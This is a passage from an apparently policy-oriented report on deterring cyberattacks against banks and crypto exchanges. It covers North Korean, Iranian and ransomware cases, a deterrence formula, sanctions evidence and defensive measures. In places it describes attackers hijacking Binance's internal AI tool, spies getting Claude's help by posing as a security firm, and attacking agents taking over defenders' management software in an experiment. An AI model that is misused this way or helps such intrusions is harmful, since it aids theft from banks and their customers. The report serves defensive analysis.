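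In September 2018 American prosecutors unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, and the Treasury sanctioned him and his employer, Chosun Expo, the same day. A year later the Treasury sanctioned the Lazarus Group and two of its offshoots, Bluenoroff and Andariel, as arms of North Korean intelligence. Prosecutors charged two more men in 2021 and accused all three of conspiring to steal more than $1.3 billion. None of them has stood trial in the United States. In January 2019 a Philippine court sentenced the manager of the Manila branch to prison for money laundering.

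The charges did not stop the hackers. A North Korea specialist told Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, that the group behind the Bangladesh theft later split into several arms. The FBI blames one of them, TraderTraitor, for the thefts from Bybit and Binance. If the hackers did turn away from central banks, it was probably because cryptocurrency exchanges were easier to rob and let them move the proceeds within minutes.

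### Bybit and Binance

In February 2025 hackers tampered with software that staff at Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, used to approve transfers. The staff thought they were approving a routine payment and sent the hackers about $1.5 billion in ether. The FBI named North Korea within days and asked the industry to block the thieves' addresses. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that about 4% of the money was frozen and that investigators had lost track of 28%.

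The Binance thieves took longer to prepare. Binance's own report dates the first breach to June, when one of its engineers installed a compromised programming tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). Binance replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September a fake recruiter took another engineer through several rounds of interviews and asked him to download a coding test that contained malware. On 29 October the thieves used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of one currency, XRP, and moved on to others.

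The FBI then asked exchanges and other platforms to refuse transactions connected with the thieves' addresses. It published more than 600 addresses, according to Kommersant's *Trump disputes the FBI's findings on North Korea's role in the Binance hack* (2026). Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency, counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and a new one every 25 seconds, Greig reported. An address that passes a check may therefore receive stolen coins later the same day. Some platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not block anyone's transactions.

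Even so, the recoveries were large. By 12 November companies and the government had frozen more than $2.7 billion, and a court had authorised the seizure or restraint of $1.2 billion of it, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). On 23 November the U.S. Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced a forfeiture action for $1.1 billion and put the total frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion. A judge must still decide who has a valid claim to the forfeited coins.

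| Theft | Amount taken | Recovered or frozen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $101 million | About $35 million within a year | 35% |
| Bybit, 2025 | About $1.5 billion | About $60 million after two months | 4% |
| Binance, 2026 | About $6.3 billion | More than $2.9 billion after 25 days | 46% |

The Secret Service credits the Binance result to speed, since it worked with companies to freeze coins within minutes. Freezing stolen coins also avoids the attribution problem, because it doesn't require identifying the thief.

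As disruption, this is the best result on record. But the thieves still got away with about $3.4 billion, more than twice the whole Bybit theft. Let *φ* be the share of the proceeds that the authorities manage to freeze. The condition for deterrence becomes:

*p* × *C* > *s* × (1 − *φ*) × *G* − *k*

The Binance theft was four times as large as the Bybit theft, so it left the thieves with more even after nearly half of it was recovered. *φ* would have had to be about 77% for it to leave them with no more than the Bybit theft did.

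### The hijacked AI tool

According to Binance's report, on 20 October the attackers used an engineer's compromised computer and one of the exchange's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. How much the AI contributed is disputed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI was the only new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said the fake recruiter, poisoned software and reused passwords were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, gives AI more weight. He told the Oxford Union that the industry suffers three or four hacks a day and that AI is helping the attackers (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*).

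Neither is a neutral source. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, and so has an interest in the attack being blamed on a fake interview, while an exchange's founder has an interest in making its attacker look formidable. Segal's account fits the published sequence of events better. Some observers thought the laundering looked like AI because it was so fast, but Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation under human supervision was more likely than an AI agent.

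The theft therefore counts as AI-enabled only if the hijacked tool did something the thieves could not easily have done without it, and the reported findings do not establish that. The bigger problem for deterrence is that the thieves used the victim's AI tool. An AI company can watch for criminals among its customers and cut them off, but these thieves were not the customer, and they destroyed their own tools and traces as they went.

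The evidence of AI is clearer in another North Korean scheme, which the FBI calls FaceStealer. It took more than $400 million over 18 months. The hackers invite a target to a video meeting and play recordings of earlier victims as if they were attending, sometimes adding AI-made deepfakes of well-known people in the industry. They then pretend there is a technical fault and offer a fix that installs malware. On 12 November the FBI and the Justice Department announced that they had disrupted the cloud servers behind the scheme and seized more than 900 webcam recordings. This raises the cost of the next attempt (*k*), although the hackers can rent new servers.

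### Why quick attribution did not deter North Korea

Whoever planned the Binance attack went ahead even though they could expect an accusation within a week, since the FBI had taken five days to blame North Korea for the Bybit theft. Several explanations fit the evidence, and more than one could be true.

An accusation does little further harm to North Korea because its government and hackers were already under heavy sanctions. On 28 October, the day before the Binance theft, the United States sanctioned people involved in schemes that place North Korean IT workers in American companies, as Reuters' *US sanctions North Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026) reported. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* lists ten individuals and one entity. These sanctions didn't test deterrence, because the thieves had already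 been inside Binance's systems for months, but they show the usual penalty, which would be small compared with a gain of billions of dollars.

Even that penalty was in doubt. On 31 October, the day of the FBI's accusation, President Trump said the United States did not yet know whether North Korea was responsible, and would talk to North Korea if it was. According to Yonhap's *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026), the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the president was still willing to talk to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. *North Korean hacking becomes a factor in US–North Korean dialogue* (Bae, 2026) describes one interpretation of Trump's caution, that he was trying to keep a summit possible. A government that wants a summit may know who carried out an attack and still do nothing, which lowers *p*.

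South Korea had the same difficulty. On 1 October, four weeks before the theft, Foreign Minister Cho Hyun proposed new unilateral sanctions, but Jung's *Policy rift emerges within Seoul over N. Korea sanctions* (2026) reported that the foreign and unification ministries disagreed because some officials put reviving dialogue first. A unification ministry official said on 5 November that Seoul had not begun to discuss sanctions over the theft because the circumstances were not fully established. The foreign ministry said it was reviewing the options. Two days later, the State Department called coordinated unilateral sanctions "a strong tool" and urged other governments to enforce existing sanctions, but announced no new ones, according to Yonhap's *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026).

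The thieves may also have passed much of the risk of seizure to launderers. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, after which the launderers bear the loss from any freeze. If that happened here, some of the money that officials recovered in November may have cost North Korea nothing directly. The recovery would still reduce what North Korea gets for stolen coins next time, because launderers who have lost money will offer less. If they paid half the face value of the $3.4 billion that escaped, North Korea would have received $1.7 billion, still more than it took from Bybit.

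Another reason, drawn from the attribution models, is that a government that expects to be blamed either way has little to lose by attacking. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, denied the theft on 3 November and accused Washington of "blindly linking" her country to every international cyber incident (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*). A guilty government would say this too. But if Pyongyang half believes it, more accusations do nothing to deter it, and a credible promise that restraint would bring relief might do more.

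One episode suggests that financial pressure can still hurt North Korea. In 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern over its North Korean business. Depositors withdrew about a third of their money within days, and the authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean funds. North Korea stayed away from nuclear talks for more than a year, partly over that small sum, which it got back in 2007. The pressure hurt because other banks, fearing the same treatment, also stopped dealing with North Korea. Its launderers now use criminal networks and software that cannot be threatened with the loss of a banking licence.

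Chainalysis, another company that traces cryptocurrency, attributes more than $13 billion in losses between 2021 and 2026 to suspected North Korean hacks. The average reported loss rose from $50 million to $185 million per attack. Sanctions have therefore not stopped the thefts, though these figures don't measure how much North Korea would have stolen without sanctions.

### Iran's attacks on American banks

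Iran's case looks most like a success for deterrence. From December 2011 hackers flooded American banks with junk traffic, occasionally at first and then almost every week from September 2012. According to the US indictment, they attacked 46 financial institutions on at least 176 days, and the banks spent tens of millions of dollars on countermeasures. The attacks ended in May 2013. In March 2016 prosecutors charged seven men who had worked for two Iranian companies on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the Treasury sanctioned several of them in 2017.

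The indictment came nearly three years after the attacks ended, and nobody had publicly threatened charges, so it can't have stopped them. At most, the indictment and the sanctions made a new campaign less likely. When the United States restored its broader sanctions on Iran in 2018, no similar wave of attacks on American banks followed in the next year or two, but by then banks were much better at absorbing junk traffic.

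Better defence explains the timing more convincingly. The FBI worked with internet companies to clean up the hijacked computers that sent the traffic, and said it had neutralised about 95% of the known ones. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the US government had also asked more than 120 countries to help block the traffic. The group that claimed the attacks announced another round in July 2013, so it had not simply lost interest, but that round caused little disruption.

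Diplomacy is the other serious explanation for why Iran's attacks on American banks ended. American and Iranian officials were talking in secret in early 2013. Iran elected Hassan Rouhani, who favoured a nuclear agreement, that June, and the two sides reached an interim deal in November. An Iranian government that wanted sanctions lifted had a reason to leave American banks alone. But Iranian hackers wiped computers at the Las Vegas Sands casino company in February 2014, during the talks, so diplomacy did not restrain them everywhere. The evidence favours denial, but diplomacy is a plausible reason why the attacks on banks did not resume.

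### Russian-speaking gangs and their launderers

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Russia rarely arrests gang members who leave Russian targets alone. In January 2022 it detained 14 suspected members of the REvil gang at the request of the United States, but this cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

In December 2019 the United States sanctioned Evil Corp, a Moscow-based gang whose malware had stolen more than $100 million from banks and their customers, and charged its alleged leader. Paying the gang's ransoms could now break American law. In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that hackers linked to the gang had switched to LockBit, a ransomware program that many criminals rent, apparently so that victims would not know whom they were paying. The sanctions disrupted the gang by reducing what it could earn under its own name,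 but they also gave it a reason to disguise itself, which made attribution harder.

In February 2024 a British-led police operation took over LockBit's servers and website, and in May officials named and sanctioned its alleged leader, Dmitry Khoroshev. LockBit was back online within days, but criminals who had rented the program now knew that police had its records. Chainalysis estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. Payments to all ransomware gangs fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. Attempts continued, however, and gangs claimed more victims than ever on their websites over the same period.

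Other takedowns have provoked retaliation. After the FBI disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, its administrator told the criminals who used its software that they could now attack hospitals. Two months later, one of them disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processes payments for much of the American health system. The company paid a $22 million ransom, and pharmacies and clinics went unpaid for weeks.

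Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange used for money laundering, kept operating for almost three years after the Treasury sanctioned it in April 2022. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers, and the company behind the stablecoin Tether, a token tied to the dollar, froze about $28 million in Garantex wallets. The exchange then shut down. According to the Treasury, the operators moved customers to a new exchange called Grinex, which the Treasury sanctioned that August.

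### What studies have found

The best measurements concern a less serious crime, the sale of denial-of-service attacks by "booter" websites for a few tens of dollars a month. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured attacks over five years with decoy servers that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic. It then tested whether the number of attacks changed after police action, allowing for the trend and the season. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018 the FBI combined arrests with the seizure of many booters at once, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

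*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) examines two later waves of seizures, which began in December 2022. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, but visits to the new addresses were down by 80 to 90%. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, while the second had little effect. Both studies compare the same market before and after, so other events in the same weeks could distort the results. Booter customers are also mostly amateurs, who might be expected to frighten more easily than professional thieves. Court cases had little effect even on them, which weakens the case for deterrence by indictment.

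The evidence that these measures deter governments is much thinner. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by 72 groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten. The fall began in mid-2014, soon after the United States charged five Chinese army officers and more than a year before China and the United States agreed not to steal each other's commercial secrets. Supporters of indictments cite this timing as evidence that they work. But Xi Jinping was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, and some groups may have become better at hiding from FireEye, which could count only the break-ins it detected.

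Sanctions in general have a longer record. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined about 200 episodes since the First World War and judged a third of them at least partly successful, including about half of those with modest aims. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes counted in an earlier edition and accepted only five, attributing most of the others to force or some other cause. Both studies cover sanctions that governments imposed, so they miss cases where the threat alone worked, which matter most for deterrence. They also provide little evidence about how sanctions affect a thief who is already under nearly every one available.

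### Stronger responses and what they cost

If ordinary penalties are too weak, a government can raise *C*, for example by hacking back. During the attacks on US banks, the US government considered breaking into Iranian networks to stop the attacks at the source but decided against it, partly for fear of escalation. The Washington Post reported that in 2017 US Cyber Command flooded the servers of North Korea's military intelligence agency with traffic to cut off its hackers' internet access. The effects were temporary by design, and the thefts continued. In 2020 Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers used by ransomware gangs, but its operators were rebuilding within weeks. Such operations can interrupt an attack at a useful moment, but each one may use up access that intelligence agencies would rather keep.

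Military force would be the harshest punishment, but against North Korea it would also be the most dangerous. The country has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul, so a strike could lead to far greater harm than any exchange has ever suffered.

**Exclusion from payment networks** is the most severe financial response. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 and the last North Korean banks in 2017. The threat of exclusion probably deters a country that depends on the network, but a country that has already been excluded has less to lose from another attack. Russia built its own messaging system after 2014 and had more reason to rely on it once Western governments cut off many of its banks in 2022. Companies in the sanctioning countries also lose trade and wait longer for Russian customers to pay them.

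The banks of a country that imposes sanctions are an obvious target for retaliation. The weekly attacks on American banks began six months after SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, and some US officials saw them as retaliation for sanctions, although others pointed to Stuxnet. In June 2023 the pro-Russian group KillNet threatened to paralyse Europe's banking system, and an attack disrupted the European Investment Bank's websites but did little harm. A state with AI agents and a list of unrepaired flaws in banking software could do more, so a finance ministry has to consider whether its banks could withstand retaliation before it recommends sanctions.

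Uncertainty about the culprit raises the expected harm from each of these responses. If a government is 90% sure it has identified the right country and is considering a measure that would do $50 billion of damage, the expected damage to an innocent country is $5 billion, before counting retaliation. Freezing an individual's account by mistake is serious for that person, but a court or the Treasury can reverse the freeze.

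Action taken against a bank by mistake may be impossible to reverse. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury proposed cutting ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, off from the American financial system, alleging that it had laundered money on a large scale, including for people connected with North Korea's missile programme. Customers withdrew about €600 million, and ABLV could no longer get enough dollars. Within eleven days the European Central Bank had declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The Treasury's measure was still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment.

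## Making attacks fail or pay less

A proposed penalty was enough to bring down the Latvian bank ABLV, so a government needs to be sure of its target before it punishes anyone. Deterrence by denial can start sooner, because an exchange can halt trading, or a bank can restore its records from a clean copy, before anyone knows who attacked or even whether anyone did.

Denial lowers the right-hand side of the condition for deterrence, *p* × *C* > *s* × (1 − *φ*) × *G* − *k*. Defenders can reduce an attack's chance of success (*s*) or its gain (*G*), freeze more of the proceeds (*φ*), or make the attempt more expensive (*k*). The useful measures depend on the kind of attack.

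### False reports

US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its previous close before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% at any time. These levels took effect on 8 April 2013, 15 days before the false AP tweet. The index reached the 7% level on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

The 2013 fall of about 1% was far too small to trigger a market-wide halt. The index had closed at 1,562.50 the day before, so the first halt would have come at about 1,453. Shares had risen earlier in the day, so even the index's lowest point after the tweet, 1,563.03, was slightly above the previous close. A halt would have required a drop of about 125 points instead of 15.

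Individual shares have their own price limits. A large company's shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, and the limit for most other shares is 10%. If a share's price stays at its limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

A market-wide halt in 2013 would have done little good. A 15-minute halt starting at the Dow's low, at about 1:10 p.m., would have lasted until 1:25, and the Dow recovered before then without one. Halts are more useful when a denial takes longer, as it did after the false tariff headline in April 2025. But that headline sent prices up, and only falls trigger market-wide halts.

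Halts also do harm. A fund that must repay its investors that afternoon cannot raise the money, and people who fear a halt may rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. The two levels were so close that investors who saw the first expected the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator dropped the rule that night. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value the funds while some of the shares they held were not trading, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

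Some false reports can be stopped cheaply at the source. In July 2023 the SEC asked X to switch off two-step login on its account because staff were having trouble getting in. The protection stayed off until after January 2024, when hackers used the account to announce falsely that the SEC had approved bitcoin exchange-traded funds. Codes sent by text message might not have stopped the hackers, who controlled the phone number, but a physical security key probably would have. Official bodies can also publish important decisions on their own websites first, so that traders and their programs can check posts against them. None of this would have helped in April 2025, when news organisations repeated a rumour about a pause in US tariffs.

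Exchanges can cancel trades afterwards, but only when prices were plainly wrong. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 they cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The trades after the AP tweet were at prices about 1% off, and both sides had meant to make them. Cancelling trades more freely would discourage the buyers who end a panic. Someone who bought cheap shares at 1:09 and sold futures to lock in the profit would be left with only the short futures position if the exchange cancelled the purchase.

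### Outages and corrupted records

A bank that has lost its records needs a copy the intruder could not reach. Many US banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme launched in 2015. Every night, members convert their customers' account data into a standard format and store it in a vault isolated from their own networks. If a bank cannot restart, another bank can use the copy to give customers access to their money.

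A backup includes any false entries already in the bank's records. If an intruder has been editing balances for 30 days and the bank keeps only the last 14 nightly backups, all of them contain false entries. Keeping monthly backups for a year would give the bank one from before the intrusion, but it may then have to replay almost two months of transactions and check them against other banks' records.

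That takes time, but under international standards, clearing houses and payment systems should plan to resume critical operations within two hours. In 2016 the same standard-setters advised operators to use judgement about when to resume, because restarting with false records could spread them to every member.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said on 15 October 2026 that banks could no longer assume their defences would hold against AI-driven attacks (Colliander, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*, 2026). The Bank is working with banks on "bare-metal" recovery, which means rebuilding systems on empty machines.

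Payments need another route while the usual one is down. In November 2023, a ransomware attack by the LockBit gang left the US arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, unable to settle US government bond trades normally. The firm sent settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. The Bank of England has a more orderly substitute. SWIFT runs a basic backup for the Bank's large-payments system on separate software. The separation is essential because a flaw in shared software could disable both routes at once.

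ICBC's US arm also ended up owing BNY Mellon about $9 billion and needed money from its Chinese parent to help repay it. A central bank can lend to cover such shortfalls. On 21 November 1985, a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver government bonds to their buyers, although it still had to pay for the bonds arriving from sellers. It borrowed $22.6 billion overnight from the New York Fed and paid about $5 million in interest, and the trouble did not spread further.

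Adrian and colleagues want central banks to include cyberattacks in their plans for emergency lending, and to run exercises that test whether a long outage could cause a shortage of cash or forced sales of assets. Emergency lending is harder after an integrity attack than it was after the 1985 fault, because a central bank lends against collateral and a bank with corrupted records may be unable to prove what it owns.

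A bank can also shut down its own systems before an attack disrupts them. Japanese banks were considering pre-emptive shutdowns in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Now the Threat Banks Must Plan Around* (2026). A planned shutdown gives customers warning and keeps records intact while engineers install fixes. But if several banks shut down together, payments would be disrupted much as they are in the New York Fed economists' simulation, so a believable threat might be enough to cause an outage.

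Banks have little commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other banks, so some governments require it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, is one of the most comprehensive of these laws. It makes firms:

- test their critical systems every year, and let expert testers attack the live systems of the most important firms at least every three years
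- restore backups on systems that are separate from the ones that failed
- report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it
- keep a register of their technology suppliers

Colliander reports that in May 2026 Sweden's financial regulator found that many of the 50 firms it had surveyed did not meet DORA's requirements, with weaknesses in their plans for continuity, crises and recovery. In September the regulator announced on-site visits to examine defences against advanced AI models.

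Suppliers are a weak point too, because a bank can't install a fix that the software's maker hasn't written. On 3 December 2026 European regulators were urged to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies (Clancy, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, 2026). DORA gives regulators some leverage. In November 2025 EU authorities placed 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under direct oversight. However, the overseers can only recommend changes, and they can fine suppliers only for withholding information or obstructing inspections. As a last resort, national regulators can tell banks to stop using a supplier, but this threat is hard to carry out if the banks have no alternative.

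### Theft

Withdrawal limits cap how much a thief can take. If an exchange lets out at most *λ* dollars an hour and takes *τ* hours to notice a theft, the thief can take no more than *λ* × *τ*. A limit of $100 million an hour and three hours to notice would have capped the theft from Binance at $300 million, about 5% of what it lost.

The limit has to be set somewhere the thief cannot change it. The Binance thieves ran their script against the service that authorises transfers, so they might have started by switching off any limit set inside that service. Limits also block honest customers' withdrawals, which in a panic gives those customers a new reason to think the exchange is failing. A patient thief may stay below the limit for weeks.

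Delays help with smaller payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment they suspect is fraudulent for up to 72 hours longer than before. This gives a clerk who has approved a transfer after a deepfake call time to ring the finance director on a known number.

Tracing lets exchanges block stolen money after a theft. Lists of the thieves' addresses go out of date quickly, so it is better for an exchange to trace each coin's history back through earlier addresses. This catches coins that have moved since the list was last updated, but it also blocks the coins of innocent people who accepted them several transfers after the theft.

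### Attacks that use AI

Making attacks more expensive used to be one of the main aims of cybersecurity, but that is getting harder. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that AI models read and write. That many tokens cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other leading models, and $50 to $100 on the cheapest models.

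Suppose a theft would bring in $20 million and computing is the only cost. At $10,000 an attempt, the attack is profitable on average unless its chance of success is below one in 2,000. At $100 an attempt, that threshold falls to one in 200,000. A real thief also pays launderers and staff, and cheap models probably fail more often. Even so, few defences can keep the chance that low, so for most targets, making attacks fail or pay less can reduce the incentive to attack but cannot replace the threat of punishment.

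Defence also costs more than attack, because a bank has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore think AI could favour attackers even if both sides adopted it equally fast. Critical flaws published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 after 1 April 2026. Defenders are finding more flaws too, and monthly security fixes for Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos. Nobody knows yet whether the supply of flaws will run down or each new model will find more.

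**Faster patching** means fixing flaws before attackers use them. According to IMF figures that Colliander quotes, in more than 70% of cases in 2026 software makers had barely closed a flaw before someone exploited it, up 20 percentage points from the year before. PYMNTS points out that to patch a flaw, a bank has to confirm the problem, test the fix, keep its systems running and show regulators what it did.

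Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, accepted that banks would struggle to fix everything and told them to rank their systems in advance, according to Adnkronos' *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). Her examples of critical areas were measures against deposit outflows and money laundering.

Banks also underinvest in finding flaws. For example, if 100 banks use the same program, finding its worst flaw might cost $1 million and save each bank an expected $200,000. Together they would save $20 million, but no bank would pay for the search alone. Aldasoro and colleagues use this kind of argument to justify coordinated scanning and information-sharing. They also recommend that operators of important systems help test new AI models before release, and that authorities rehearse break-ins through suppliers' software on much shorter timetables.

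**Defensive AI systems** monitor networks for unusual behaviour and can isolate a compromised computer far faster than a person can. Isolation works better if the network already has internal barriers, like those that held off the attacking agents in the *Synthetic APTs* experiment.

An automated defender can also cause an outage by mistaking a busy payment server for an intruder and disconnecting it. It is a valuable target for hijackers too, because it has the authority to shut machines down. The attacking agents in that experiment usually took over the defenders' management program, and the Binance thieves used one of the exchange's AI tools.

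**Early access to the strongest models** would let banks find their own flaws first, and Aldasoro and colleagues recommend ensuring that defenders get it before attackers. National security rules complicate this. In June 2026 President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news) reports that the leaders then discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access for defensive work. Katayama has been negotiating access for Japan's largest banks. Attacks on major South Korean banks, including Shinhan and KB Kookmin, have exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, and Colliander reports that the hackers are said to have used advanced AI tools.

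**Monitoring by AI companies** can stop an attack and provide evidence of who was behind it. After detecting the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts, warning the targets and working with the authorities.

Monitoring is difficult because defenders and attackers ask a model for much the same things. The spies in 2025 told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm. AI companies can check customers before giving them the most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI does by offering its most advanced cyber model only to verified defenders. This also makes the remaining misuse easier to trace, since the company knows who each customer is. These checks have no effect on people who run open-weight models, or on thieves who use the victim's own account.

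### The G7's joint exercises

On 16 October 2026, in Bangkok, the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold joint tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated AI-driven attack on the financial system. Colliander, citing Reuters, reports that Katayama announced the decision. The exercises will test how financial authorities respond, and the results will feed into revised crisis manuals. Private banks may take part in some scenarios.

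The French presidency was vaguer in its official statement, saying only that ministers had discussed how the most advanced AI models affect cyber risk and how to strengthen their collective preparedness. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* treated this as partial confirmation. By the next day the G7 had not published dates or scenarios, according to InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026).

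The October decision mainly adds AI to the scenarios of cyberattack exercises the G7 was already holding. G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026) reports that a 2024 exercise involved 23 financial authorities and that, after another ended on 18 May 2026, the group adopted a strategy of holding them more often. In December 2025 the group had also published principles for aligning members' responses, which ABA Banking Journal's *G7 paper seeks to align financial sector cyber incident responses across borders* (2025) describes as non-binding.

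Rehearsals could shorten an outage, because officials would already know whom to call and which payments to restore first. They could also deter attacks, but only if attackers believe the system would recover quickly. A government can show that it recovers well without revealing a secret weapon, so it has less need to rely on unverifiable claims than it does with cyberweapons. But it would have to publish something about the results, and if they were poor, attackers would learn where to aim. The exercises' stated aims also don't include agreeing on who carried out an attack, which allies would need to do before punishing anyone together.

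### Attackers who need the system

Some attackers hold back because a successful attack would hurt them too. Nye calls this entanglement and treats it as a means of deterrence separate from punishment and denial. It works even if the target is undefended and nobody identifies the attacker.

Let *e* be the attacker's own loss if the attack succeeds. Leaving aside frozen proceeds, the attacker holds back if:

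*p* × *C* + *s* × *e* > *s* × *G* − *k*

Suppose a state values a three-day outage in a rival's payment system at $5 billion, has an even chance of causing one, and would lose $8 billion through its own banks if it succeeded. Its expected gain is $2.5 billion and its expected loss is $4 billion, so it has reason to hold back without any threat, even if the attack costs nothing. If the state's ties to the rival's banks shrink and its own loss falls to $3 billion, the attack is worth $1 billion on average, and deterring it would take an expected punishment of more than that.

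Russia's ties to Western finance have shrunk since 2022, and North Korea's exposure, *e*, is close to zero. Even a state with a lot to lose may underestimate its exposure. NotPetya, for example, spread back into Russia and hit the state-controlled oil company Rosneft.

Shared exposure also does little to deter smaller attacks. Spying on a bank or robbing one exchange barely damages the wider system, so a state that depends on the system can still do either. Shared exposure is a weaker deterrent, too, when an attacker can confine the damage to one country.

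For anyone who has bet on falling prices, *e* is negative, because the damage adds to the profit. In April 2017 Sergej Wenergold bought options that would pay out if shares in the German football club Borussia Dortmund fell, then bombed the team's bus. He left letters at the scene that blamed Islamists, but investigators found him through the options, which his bank had reported as suspicious. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The attack involved no hacking or AI, but exchanges could look for similar trades after a cyberattack.

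### Do better defences deter?

Reducing the harm from an attack does not always reduce the attacker's gain. A bank that recovers in an hour takes away most of the reward for a saboteur, who wants the outage, but a quick recovery does not reduce the gain of a thief who already has the money.

| Measure | Effect on a thief | Effect on a saboteur | Effect on a trader betting on a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
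| Software fixes and internal barriers | Lower chance of success | Lower chance of success | None if the plan is only a rumour |
| Withdrawal limits | Smaller gain | None | None |
| Fast recovery from clean copies | Almost none | Smaller gain | Smaller gain, since prices recover sooner |
| Trading halt | None | May add to the disruption | Smaller gain if a denial arrives before trading resumes |

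Ransomware is a useful test of this approach, because good backups take away the gangs' main threat. Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs, found that 85% of the victims it advised paid in early 2019 and about 25% in late 2024. Its clients are not a random sample, but the fall in the share who paid is too large to dismiss. Many gangs responded by also stealing data and threatening to publish it, which backups cannot prevent, and the gangs claimed more victims than ever. Better defence cut their income per attack without reducing the number of attempts.

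Attackers also move to weaker targets. Britain introduced chip-and-PIN payment cards in the mid-2000s, which made stolen or copied cards harder to use in shops. Losses on purchases made without the card present, mostly by phone and online, rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008, and total card fraud rose too. Some of that increase came from the growth of online shopping.

Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, and found signs of crime moving elsewhere in 26% of observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measures did not cover, perhaps because offenders did not know how far the protection reached. These findings may not apply to cyberattacks, because a hacker in Pyongyang can reach a bank in Dhaka as easily as one in New York, whereas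 a burglar has to travel.

AI may change this pattern. A gang with ten skilled people has to choose its targets, so one bank's stronger defences push it towards another, but a gang with thousands of AI agents can attack both. The stronger bank still benefits from its defences, since an attack on it is more likely to fail, but the weaker bank would have been attacked anyway. Adrian and colleagues expect banks in poorer countries to be among the weaker targets, partly because they have fewer defensive tools.

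Attacks on weaker banks also threaten stronger ones, which receive payments from them. In the New York Fed's simulation, losing several small banks at once could badly impair the whole network. Once a large bank's own defences are strong enough, it would protect itself better by paying to fix the software that smaller banks use than by adding another layer to those defences.
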